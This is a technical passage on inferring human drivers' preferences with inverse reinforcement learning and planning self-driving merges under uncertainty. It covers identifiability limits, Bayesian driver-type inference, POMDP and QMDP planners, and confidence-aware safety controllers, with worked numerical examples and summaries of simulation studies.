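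Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much the reward can vary while still fitting the behaviour of a noisily rational person in one environment. With 100 situations and three actions in each, the reward has 300 numbers. Even complete knowledge of the behaviour provides only 200 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each situation add up to one. The missing 100 are the long-run values that the person places on being in each situation. For any choice of those values, exactly one reward fits the behaviour. Observation therefore doesn't separate what a driver enjoys now from what the driver expects to gain later. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this to the model rather than to any particular algorithm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement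 Learning*, add that rewards in situations the person never reaches are also undetermined.

Most driving studies remove much of this freedom by making the reward a weighted sum of a few features. With only delay and closeness as features, for example, the shaped reward above is impossible, because neither feature gives a bonus for easing off. This protection depends on having the right features, and it weakens as engineers add more.

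### Features that move together

Under the noisily rational model, the odds between two options a and b depend only on how their features differ:

log [P(a)/P(b)] = β w·(f(a) − f(b))

If two features always change by the same amount from one option to another, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose a car is always close behind the driver at the merge, so each second the driver loses by yielding also delays the follower by a second. A selfish driver puts a weight of 1 on their own time and 0 on the follower's, and a considerate driver does the reverse. Both have a closeness weight of 0.5. For both, yielding has a reward of −2 and holding a reward of −1, so both yield 27% of the time. If nobody is behind, the selfish driver still yields 27% of the time, but the considerate driver has no reason to avoid the delay and yields 73% of the time. A similar problem arises if two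 cars barely affect each other, because their driving then doesn't show how much either driver cares about the other.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of curvature, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values in a given direction. If the driver's and follower's delays are equal, moving weight from the driver's time to the follower's doesn't change the fit, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no amount of data can separate the two weights. If the delays differ slightly, the curvature is small but positive. It grows with the square of the difference, so a difference one tenth as large requires about 100 times as much data.

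The remedy is to watch the same driver in different conditions. A few merges with nobody behind would distinguish the selfish driver from the considerate one. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant, if the person's behaviour in both is fully known. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition. Each environment gives equations that link the reward to the long-run values, and together the equations must leave only one number undetermined.

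Villin and colleagues used small artificial worlds, each with 20 situations and five actions, to test the benefit of learning from varied worlds. They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations, used them to plan in 1,000 unfamiliar worlds, and measured the worst loss. When all 100 demonstrations came from one world, the loss was nearly six times as large as when they came from ten worlds that differed to a similar degree. With ten worlds that differed less evenly, spreading out the demonstrations reduced the loss by only a fifth. Their theory also includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove, because some unfamiliar worlds depend on parts of the reward that none of the training worlds revealed. Assuming the wrong rationality coefficient adds another error.

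These results require the reward to stay the same while the conditions change, which is doubtful on a road. A driver may leave a larger gap in the rain because closeness matters more then. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, studied the equivalent problem for a robot arm near a stove. The user's concern for safety is constant, but distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. In their method, people first judge which of two scenes does better on a single feature, and then separately choose which scene they prefer. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and 12 people successfully taught the system their own preferences. An engineer could ask a car's owner such questions, but couldn't ask other drivers observed on the road.

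### Preferences, beliefs and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the driver is noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals about a person whose rationality is unknown. They describe the person by a reward function and a planning process, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function can produce the observed behaviour when paired with a suitable planning process. A driver who yields at merges might dislike being close to other cars and plan well, or might like being close and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want.

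Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planning process together. Any explanation that fits must generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But adding a few lines to that program gives a complete explanation in which the person wants nothing and simply acts that way. Adding a few different lines gives a person whose reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. A sensible reward and its exact opposite are also about equally simple, because it takes only a few lines to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planning process seek the worst outcome instead of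 the best. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. More observation doesn't help, since they already assume complete knowledge of the behaviour.

Driver models fix the features and the error model in advance, which limits how much of this applies to them. In the exponential formula, the reversed explanation combines a negative rationality coefficient with weights of the opposite sign, which leaves their product and the predictions unchanged. Engineers exclude it by requiring the coefficient to be positive. The exponential rule excludes the driver who wants nothing, because under that rule such a driver would act at random. A short list of features generally excludes the reward for "whatever the driver does", because no weighted sum of delay and closeness would equal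 it in every situation. The remaining ambiguities are the ones described above, and varied driving can remove many of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that estimating drivers' weights is hopeless, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions would allow researchers to infer the rest.

The theorem shows that the inferred reward parameters depend partly on the model's assumptions, and a good fit is weak evidence that those assumptions are right. Suppose a cautious driver fails to notice the merging car in 30% of merges and then holds position with a probability of 0.9, so that the driver yields 65% of the time overall. A model without inattention would fit a closeness weight of 1.3 instead of the true 2 and would still reproduce the 65% exactly, so the error could not be detected from the record of those merges.

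A false belief can have the same effect as a low weight. The aggressive driver has a closeness weight of 0.5 and expects holding to add 2 units of closeness, for a penalty of 1. A cautious driver with a weight of 2 might wrongly expect the merging car to drop back, so that holding would add only half a unit. The penalty is again 1, so both drivers yield 27% of the time. If the merging car is clearly committed, the cautious driver no longer makes this mistake and yields 88% of the time, while the aggressive driver still yields 27% of the time.

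In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023), Wei, McDonald and colleagues model both a driver's preferences and the driver's beliefs about how traffic will develop. They used 1,254 recorded car-following trajectories, averaging 14 seconds, from a stretch of highway in China. They note that the driving alone can't distinguish drivers who want a short gap from drivers who believe the gap will grow. To address this, they added a prior, an assumption built in before fitting, that favours beliefs which predict the recorded traffic accurately.

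With that prior, the fitted preferences were a gap of 18 metres and no difference in speed from the car ahead, which is plausible. The model also predicted acceleration better than the Intelligent Driver Model. The ambiguity reappeared when Wei and colleagues examined the trajectory their model had predicted worst. They suggest that drivers with the same beliefs may have chosen different actions, or that drivers may have formed different beliefs after seeing similar traffic, but the data were not enough to tell which.

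### An inattentive driver at the merge

A self-driving car has to deal with the same ambiguity within seconds. Add a third type to the merge example: a cautious driver who has not noticed the merging car and so holds position 90% of the time. The planner starts with probabilities of 0.4 for cautious, 0.4 for aggressive and 0.2 for inattentive. Bayes' rule then gives these results, treating repeated holds as independent:

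| Type | Probability of holding | At the start | After one hold | After four holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Aggressive | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Inattentive | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

When the planner considered only two types, a single hold raised the probability of "aggressive" to 0.86. With an inattentive type added, the probability is only 0.56, and much of the difference goes to a driver who would have preferred to yield. After four holds, inattention is the more likely explanation, but only because the planner assumes that inattentive drivers hold more often than aggressive ones. If both held 73% of the time, "aggressive" would remain twice as likely as "inattentive" however long the planner watched, because the ratio would depend only on the starting probabilities.

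This makes it important to base the starting probabilities on evidence, such as how often drivers on that kind of road are distracted. Another kind of signal, such as whether the driver has glanced towards the ramp, would help more. Suppose a camera can detect this glance, and that attentive drivers glance 80% of the time and inattentive ones 10% of the time. After one hold and a glance, the probability of inattention falls from 0.35 to 0.06. After one hold and no glance, it rises to 0.70. However, the camera may not get a clear enough view at freeway distances, and a driver can look at a car without registering it.

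An engineer can direct a cooperative person's attention and see what changes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that collects a set of demonstrations, points out features that the set left unclear, and then asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that the person's reward stays the same throughout but allows a different rationality coefficient for each feature in each set. If a person ignored a feature at first but respected it once reminded, they probably cared about it all along and weren't paying attention to it.

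Software can also estimate preferences and beliefs together, if something from outside the data limits one of them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was known, because a server wants to win the game, so the choice of serve could reveal what the players believed about their chances. Nobody has a comparable score for driving, so the alternative is to restrict the beliefs. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate a person's reward and their beliefs about the environment at the same time, using a prior on how accurate those beliefs are likely to be. In simulated robot-control tasks, the learned behaviour was more robust when the prior treated the person's beliefs as very accurate. That assumption seems sensible for a skilled driver whose style the car will copy, but it is a poor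 one for strangers, because drivers who have misjudged the traffic are among those the planner most needs to recognise.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Several rewards may still fit the observed driving, and the car needs some basis for choosing its actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Many use whichever fitting reward the algorithm happens to return, which works well only if that reward is close to the true one. Some plan for the worst reward that fits, and others average over all the rewards that fit.

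*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), also by Lazzati and Metelli, takes the worst-case approach. They measure how much the ambiguity could reduce performance in a particular task, then choose whatever performs best under the least favourable reward. If the possible reduction is small, the engineer can ignore the ambiguity in that task. The drawback is excessive caution, because a planner that always prepared for the least cooperative driver consistent with the evidence would often wait on the ramp when it could have merged.

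A trajectory's reward is a weighted sum, so its average over many sets of weights equals its reward under the average weights. The software can therefore plan once with the average weights when optimizing the car's own objective. It can't rely on them to predict other drivers, since the average weight gave the wrong probability of yielding in the two-type merge example.

An average also depends on which rewards count as equally likely, and Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all weights as equally likely is not neutral about behaviour. Suppose yielding adds one second of delay, holding adds two units of closeness, and each weight is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Yielding is then better for 75% of the possible pairs of weights, so this prior strongly favours yielding before any driving is observed. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that make all behaviours equally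 likely before any observation. For drivers, frequencies from recorded traffic would probably be a better starting point, since most drivers are more likely to do some things than others.

An engineer who knows what kind of mistake people make can still end up with the wrong objective. Many people give extra weight to the immediate future, which a constant discount factor can't represent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, for most such patterns, any reward has an alternative that produces the same human behaviour but a different best plan for a machine with a constant discount factor. A car could therefore model its owner's impatience correctly, learn from the owner's driving, and still plan for something the owner doesn't want.

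### When correct predictions are enough

A planner at a merge doesn't need to know why another driver behaves a certain way if it can predict what the driver will do, and in many situations it can. For the selfish and considerate drivers, the planner knows only the sum of two weights, but that sum is enough to predict either driver whenever a car is close behind. The predictions hold even for delays longer than any in the recording, as long as the follower loses as much time as the driver. In general, if the features are right and the driver is noisily rational, the planner can predict a choice whenever the differences between the options are combinations of differences it has already observed. Rawat and Rust report similar results from economics, where some predictions about new circumstances are reliable even though the reward remains partly unknown.

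Predictions learned from observed driving can fail when the planner creates a situation unlike those observed. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern found under the old circumstances may not hold under new ones. A self-driving car changes other drivers' circumstances whenever it moves into a gap.

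Suppose the driver at the merge has held position once. A planner that considers only cautious and aggressive drivers now estimates a 35% probability that the driver will yield, close to the 27% estimated by a planner that also considers inattentive drivers. The self-driving car then starts to move into the lane. Holding position would now add 10 units of closeness instead of 2, while yielding would still delay the driver by 2 seconds. A cautious driver would almost certainly yield, and an aggressive driver would yield with a probability of 95%, but an inattentive driver, who has not seen the car, would still yield only 10% of the time. The planner with two types therefore estimates a 4% chance that the driver will keep coming, while the planner with three types estimates 34%.

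Weights fitted in advance can be further off. For the driver who overlooks the merging car in 30% of merges, the fitted closeness weight of 1.3 matched the recorded behaviour perfectly. In the new situation, that weight implies the driver will hold position in about one in 60,000 merges, but the true rate is 27%.

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few such moments, so they can do little to correct these errors. *MA-UITD* (2026), which presents a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, warns that reward estimates outside the observed situations depend largely on the choice of model and the penalties used in fitting. It leaves the joint estimation of beliefs and rewards to future work. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about AI systems, suggests a more cautious approach, which is to consider every action the agent might take under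 any view of the world consistent with its past behaviour. At the merge, a planner using this approach would keep "inattentive" as a possible explanation even after many observations that "aggressive" explains equally well. It could also make a small, reversible movement towards the lane and watch whether the driver reacts.

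## Simulated freeway tests of planning with uncertain estimates

In the merge example, suppose merging in front is worth +6 to the self-driving car if the driver yields and −6 if not, and dropping back to wait is worth 0. If the driver yields with probability p, merging is worth 6p − 6(1 − p) = 12p − 6 on average, so the car should merge whenever p is above one half.

The planner computes p from its belief about the driver. Before the driver has done anything, the planner considers "cautious" and "aggressive" equally likely, so p is 0.575 and merging is worth +0.9. After the driver holds position once, p falls to 0.355 and merging is worth −1.7, so the right decision changes from merging to waiting.

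Merging is worth +4.6 against a cautious driver and −2.8 against an aggressive one, so the car should merge if the probability that the driver is aggressive is below 0.62. This limit depends on the penalty for a failed merge, and would drop to 0.18 if the penalty were 20 instead of 6.

### Four ways to plan with a belief

The simplest planner assumes that every driver is average. At the average closeness weight of 1.25, the driver yields 62% of the time and merging is worth +1.5. The planner keeps this estimate whatever the driver does, so it still merges after the hold, when merging is actually worth −1.7.

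A planner can instead pick the most likely driver type and treat it as certain. After the hold, this planner picks "aggressive" and correctly waits. It does badly when one type is only slightly more likely than the other. Suppose a failed merge carries a penalty of 20 and the planner estimates a 60% chance that the driver is cautious. The planner merges, because merging in front of a cautious driver has a value of +2.9. It ignores the 40% chance that the driver is aggressive, in which case merging has a value of −13.0. The expected value of merging over both types is −3.5.

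A method called QMDP does take this average. It calculates the value of each action against each type, assuming the planner will know the type from the next step onwards, then averages these values, weighted by the belief. When the only choice is between merging now and giving up, there are no later steps, so QMDP gives the correct values of +0.9 and −1.7.

The most thorough planner treats the merge as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions when part of the situation is hidden. It builds a tree of possible futures containing the car's possible actions, the driver's possible responses, the updated belief after each response, and the car's next choice under that belief. The planner therefore accounts for the information the car will gain from those responses.

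QMDP and the POMDP tree search differ when the car can postpone its decision. Suppose it can either watch the driver for one more moment before deciding, with a delay penalty of 1, or creep towards the lane line, with a penalty of 1.2. For simplicity, we assume that creeping makes the driver's type obvious. The table shows what each planner calculates at the start, when the types are equally likely. The planner that assumes the most likely type is correct has to break a tie, and here it picks "cautious".

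| Planner | Merge now | Watch, then decide | Creep, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an average driver | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Trusts the most likely type | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| QMDP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| POMDP tree search | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

QMDP overestimates the value of watching because it assumes that the car will know the driver's type afterwards and merge only in front of cautious drivers, which gives ½ × 4.6 − 1 = 1.3. Watching actually reveals only one more action. With probability 0.575 the driver yields, and merging is then worth 2.85. Otherwise the driver holds and the car gives up. Watching is therefore worth 0.575 × 2.85 − 1 = 0.6. QMDP also never accepts the extra penalty for creeping, because it assumes the car will learn the type anyway. Only the tree search chooses to creep, which is the best option here.

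### The simulated drivers

*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) measured how much such differences matter on a simulated freeway. The self-driving car had to get from the rightmost to the leftmost of four lanes as quickly as possible, with up to ten other cars on the road. Its sensors measured every car's position and speed exactly, but it had to infer how each driver would behave.

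The study infers behaviour parameters, not rewards, so its results are only indirectly relevant to reward parameters. They show what a planner gains from knowing hidden facts about drivers. A planner that estimated reward weights could use the same tree search but would need more computation.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets each car's acceleration:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g*/g)²]

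g* = g₀ + Tv + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, g the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which it is closing that gap. The exponent δ is usually 4. The desired gap g* is the sum of a minimum distance g₀, the distance covered in the desired time gap T, and an extra allowance when the car is closing in. The parameter a is the maximum acceleration, and b is the driver's comfortable deceleration. On an empty road the car speeds up until v reaches v₀, and in traffic it brakes when the actual gap falls too far below g*.

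A rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", decides when to change lanes. It first checks that the car behind in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a safe limit. The driver then changes lanes if

own gain + p × (gain of new follower + gain of old follower) > threshold

Each gain is the change in that car's acceleration, and here p is the politeness factor, which sets how much the driver counts the effect on others. Sunberg and colleagues used these values, with the normal driver exactly halfway between the extremes:

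| Parameter | Aggressive | Normal | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 38.9 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| Desired time gap (s) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Minimum distance (m) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Comfortable deceleration (m/s²) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Politeness factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safe braking limit (m/s²) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lane-change threshold (m/s²) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

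These differences are large. For example, if a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind another car at the same speed, and δ is 4, an aggressive driver accelerates at 0.9 m/s² while a timid one brakes at 1.2 m/s². The two can also make different decisions about changing lanes. Suppose a lane change would increase the driver's own acceleration by 0.5 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 0.8 and increase the old follower's by 0.1. The aggressive driver counts only its own gain and changes lanes, while the timid driver adds all three changes, gets −0.2, and stays in its lane.

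### What perfect knowledge would be worth

Sunberg and colleagues compared three planners with an omniscient planner that was given every driver's parameters. The baseline treated all drivers as normal. The second ran a particle filter for each car and planned with only the most likely set of parameters. The third was a POMDP tree search that started from the whole belief distribution over parameters. All of them used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and runs more simulations of the actions that look promising.

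Positions and speeds can take any value, so no two simulated futures are exactly alike. A tree that kept every one would be very wide and only one step deep, so the software limits how many outcomes it keeps for each action. With the study's settings, it keeps about nine outcomes after trying an action 500 times.

Each planner received a reward for every time step in the left lane and a penalty whenever any car braked harder than 4 m/s². Sunberg and colleagues varied the penalty from 1 to 32 and ran 500 simulations at each of six settings, which gave a curve of speed against hard braking for each planner.

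When drivers' traits were unrelated to each other and the car was allowed to cause an average of 0.5 hard brakes per trip, the omniscient planner reached the left lane 9 seconds (50%) sooner than the baseline. When the car had to get there in an average of 10 seconds, the omniscient planner caused 0.4 fewer hard brakes per trip than the baseline, also a reduction of about 50%.

The share of this gap that a real planner could close depended on the correlation between the driver parameters. Sunberg and colleagues varied that correlation while keeping each parameter's range the same. With no correlation, the tree search closed about half the gap, and the planner that treated the most likely estimate as correct did little better than the baseline. With a correlation of 0.75, both planners closed most of the gap, and with perfect correlation they closed all of it.

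The explanation is that cars on a freeway spend most of their time near their desired speed. A few seconds of observation reveal that speed but almost nothing about politeness or braking, which matter when the self-driving car moves in. If the traits are perfectly correlated, speed reveals the rest. A driver who wants to travel at 36 m/s is about three quarters of the way from timid to aggressive, so the desired time gap must be 1.26 seconds and the politeness factor 0.26. If the traits are unrelated, the politeness factor could still be anything from 0 to 1. The planner then gains from keeping the whole range in mind, as the tree search does. (The tree search also ran 2,500 simulations per decision against 500 for the others, which may account for some of its advantage.)

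The same problem would affect reward weights. Watching a driver cruise provides a lot of information about how much the driver values speed but very little about how much the driver minds delaying others, unless people who value speed also tend to care less about others.

It is unclear whether real drivers' traits are that closely related. *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling* (2014) fitted a different acceleration model to individual drivers. Four of its parameters had no correlation above 0.34 with any other parameter, well short of 0.75. But errors in the fitted values would make the true correlations look weaker, and an acceleration model can't show whether fast drivers are less polite about changing lanes. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) reports several strong correlations, but they are within the estimate for a single driver, so they don't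 show whether people with one trait tend to have another. They arise because different combinations of parameters explain that driver's recording almost equally well, which makes the parameters harder to infer.

### The follow-up study and wrong driver models

In their follow-up, Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave the car a stricter task. It had to complete its three lane changes within 1,000 metres, and a trip counted as unsafe if any car braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s. They ran 5,000 simulations for each planner at each of five safety settings and gave every planner the same number of simulated futures per decision.

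They added QMDP, a more capable POMDP tree search called POMCPOW, and a planner that used the average of the belief instead of its most likely value. They also added a second baseline that used the distribution of traits across the population but modeled each driver's traits as redrawn at every step, so its plans did not account for learning about individual drivers.

The baseline planner that assumed that all drivers were normal got the car to the left lane on most trips, but many of those trips were unsafe. The baseline that redrew the drivers' traits could be very safe but never succeeded on more than 80% of trips, because it planned as if every driver might turn aggressive at any moment. Compared with these baselines, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe trips or raised the success rate by 50%.

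The planner that used the average of the belief usually beat the baselines, but it was overconfident. Its success rate was high, but too many of its trips were unsafe. QMDP did better, and POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some cases, mainly when traits were uncorrelated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute the small difference between QMDP and POMCPOW to the task, which didn't require the car to give anything up to gain information. All three planners nearly matched the omniscient planner when traits were perfectly correlated, but even POMCPOW fell well short of it when traits were uncorrelated.

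Raising the penalty for unsafe driving sometimes made a trip more likely to be unsafe. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that a more cautious planner stays on the road longer before completing its lane changes, so it has more time to run into situations that its driver model doesn't predict. In support of this, hard braking per kilometre still fell as the penalty rose.

QMDP's good results matter because it is much easier to compute. In *Vec-QMDP*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a fast version in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded city scenes. On 272 difficult scenes with traffic that reacted to the car, it scored 84.2 and needed at most 14 milliseconds per plan. Two fuller POMDP tree searches scored 83.1 and 82.8 and took 503 and 259 milliseconds. The fast version also examined about 150 times as many futures per millisecond as the quicker of the two, so its score may reflect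 speed more than the merits of QMDP. It treated the path each road user would take as hidden, but its search kept those paths fixed whatever the car did, so the study didn't test whether QMDP can predict a driver's reaction to a merge.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested planners with incorrect assumptions about how drivers vary. Wrong assumptions about correlation between traits did little harm, although assuming correlation helped when the traits were perfectly correlated. The range of traits mattered more. To test it, they kept the planner's assumed range fixed and made the true range between 0.2 and 2 times as wide. At a factor of 2, for example, drivers' desired time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the planner's assumed range was still 1 to 2 seconds. Performance fell substantially when the true range was wider than the assumed one, but assuming too wide a range had almost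 no effect. They therefore recommend starting with a range wider than the true one.

In all these tests, the simulated drivers still followed the IDM and MOBIL. The planner used the same rules, so only its parameter values were wrong. Sunberg and Kochenderfer regard this reliance on the two rules as the study's main weakness, because researchers developed them to simulate traffic flow, not to predict individual drivers. The rules also leave out drivers' intentions.

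Real drivers fit the IDM less well than simulated ones. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) fitted the IDM and a second model to three recorded trajectories, and errors of 11% to 30% remained. The paper attributes a large part of the error to drivers whose behaviour changes over time, whereas each simulated driver's parameters stay constant. The right starting range can also depend on the type of vehicle. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) found that, in traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles, the fitted IDM parameters varied so much with the types of the following and leading vehicles that one distribution could not represent them all. The 50% gap is therefore more useful as evidence that hidden traits matter than as a forecast of what a car would gain on a real freeway.

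### Mistaking an aggressive driver for a cautious one

If the planner treats an aggressive driver at the merge as certainly cautious, it predicts a 12% chance that the driver will refuse to yield, when the true chance is 73%. The opposite mistake makes the car wait behind someone who would probably have let it in. With a penalty of 20 for a failed merge, the first mistake loses 13.0 compared with waiting, while the second loses only 2.9. This difference is the main reason to worry about overconfidence in a driver's cooperation.

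The planner can correct the mistake only if it starts with a nonzero probability that the driver is "aggressive". Each time the driver holds, the odds of "aggressive" rise about sixfold. In the original example, where a failed merge has a penalty of 6, a planner that starts at 5% needs two holds before it waits. One that starts at 0.1% needs five, and by then the merge may be over.

In the on-ramp tests of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, three of the comparison planners predicted how the other driver would respond to the car's own plan, but overestimated how cooperative the driver would be. This overconfidence caused collisions in 15%, 20% and 25% of the 20 runs. The planner with the 20% collision rate considered only the most likely response, like the planner that trusts the most likely type.

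All three used the same collision penalty as the collision-free planner. The penalty depended on the predicted probability of a collision, so when the prediction was too optimistic, the penalty was too small. A planner that ignored its own influence on the other driver was slower and more cautious, but it still collided in 10% of runs. These rates are rough because there were so few runs, but they show that a safety check can fail for the same reason as the plan it checks.

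### Limits that do not depend on the estimate

One safeguard is to restrict the car's actions regardless of its estimate of the driver's parameters. In both Sunberg studies, the planner can choose only actions that would let the car stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked at the physical limit of 8 m/s². At that rate, a self-driving car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 56 metres to stop and a car ahead travelling at 25 m/s needs about 39, so the gap must be at least 17 metres when the braking starts. The software also removes any lane change that would lead to a crash. These restrictions prevent a bad estimate from making the car run into the vehicle ahead, though it can still make the car slow or annoying.

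This limit gives less protection from a driver behind. The simulated drivers always brake in time when someone moves in front of them, because the IDM and MOBIL don't produce crashes. A distracted driver on a real road might not brake. Because no collision was possible in either study, both counted hard braking instead.

Engineers can set a stricter limit by assuming that the other driver is hostile. They calculate in advance every combination of positions and speeds from which such a driver could force a collision, whatever the car does. A safety controller takes over from the planner whenever the car reaches the edge of that set. This method needs no estimate of the driver's character, but because it assumes every driver is hostile, the controller often takes over when there is no real danger.

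### Predictions that widen when the driver model fits badly

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed a compromise in which the rationality coefficient measures how well the model currently explains a person, whatever the reason for a poor fit. The software keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of the coefficient and updates it by Bayes' rule. When the person does something unlikely under the model, low values become more probable and the predictions spread out. Older observations gradually lose influence, so confidence can recover.

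Suppose the planner at the merge models an aggressive driver as cautious, but assigns a probability of 0.2 to a coefficient of zero, at which the driver would yield half the time. The predicted probability that the driver yields starts at 0.80, then falls to 0.69 after the driver holds once and to 0.57 after the driver holds twice. The prediction becomes less confident even though the planner never models the driver as aggressive.

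It would still merge, because merging at 0.57 is worth +0.8 in the original example. More holds would lower the prediction only to 0.5. Wider predictions therefore protect the car only if the planner also strictly limits risk. Fisac and colleagues rejected any plan with a predicted collision probability above 1%, and under that rule even a small loss of confidence can rule out a manoeuvre. Their method can also estimate the coefficient and the driver's type together, which would let the planner recognise the aggressive driver.

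Their tests used a small drone and people on foot, not cars. A simulated drone flew among recordings of sixteen people walking a total of 48 paths. Sometimes the person walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model didn't include. In those cases, a drone that updated its confidence kept further from the person and reached its goal sooner than drones with fixed high or fixed low confidence. When the person headed for a destination missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating drone reached its goal several seconds sooner. When the model was complete, updating made little difference. The recorded people could not react to the drone, so the tests leave out the interaction that makes merging difficult.

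*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to driving. Its driver model uses reward weights from inverse reinforcement learning and assumes that one driver leads and the other responds. The safety controller still guards against the worst case, but only among actions that the model rates as reasonably likely. If the model fits badly, more actions count as likely, and the controller returns to guarding against every possible action. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the controller took over from the planner, over 20 simulated encounters of each kind.

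| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, adaptive | Highway, worst case | Highway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these encounters ended in a collision. The adaptive controller interfered much less than the worst-case controller with drivers who fitted the model, and almost as much with distracted drivers. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate and relied entirely on the model, 25% of roundabout encounters with a distracted driver ended in a collision. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that tracking confidence prevents crashes. However, the distracted driver kept the same controls throughout, which makes the mismatch easier to detect than it might be in traffic.

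Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. Fewer encounters counted as unsafe under the adaptive limits than under the worst-case limits, but people still regularly drove in ways that the adaptive limits would have prevented.

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines the two safeguards in sequence. The software first checks whether the other car could cause a collision in the worst case. If not, it raises no alarm. If so, it estimates the probability of a collision from predictions whose spread depends on their recent accuracy. The method was tested on recordings from German highways of 100 lane changes and 100 cars that stayed in lane. Adjusting the spread raised the accuracy of positions predicted two seconds ahead from 30% to 39% for lane changes and from 45%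 to 53% for cars that stayed in lane. In the examples described, the software settled on the narrowest available spread, so the gain there apparently came from narrowing predictions that had been too wide. A simulated test of a dangerous cut-in is more relevant to safety. About 2.6 seconds before the crash, the adjusted method put the probability of a collision at close to 0.20, compared with 0.10 without the adjustment.

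A planner can also keep the car further from drivers whose traits it has estimated with less certainty. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) add to the required safety margin an amount proportional to the variance of the estimated trait. In 5,000 simulations of lane merges and intersections without signals, their planner succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings, with collision rates of 1.2% and 1.4%. These were the best results among the planners they compared. Their analysis of the method assumes that the variance correctly reflects how wrong the estimate is likely to be.

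That assumption fails for the inattentive driver if the planner considers only cautious and aggressive types. The variance of the closeness weight halves after one hold and drops to a tenth of its starting value after two, so the extra margin almost disappears while the planner's estimate settles on the wrong explanation. Tracking the rationality coefficient doesn't necessarily help either. An aggressive driver with a coefficient of 1 holds 73% of the time, and one with a coefficient of 2 holds 88% of the time, so a driver who keeps holding because of a phone looks like a very consistent aggressive driver. The planner's confidence rises, and it predicts that the driver will brake once the car moves in. A limit that doesn't depend on the estimate would still protect the car. For example, a rule could let the car start to merge only while it can still get back to the ramp if the other driver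 doesn't brake.

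## Estimating rewards when drivers respond to each other

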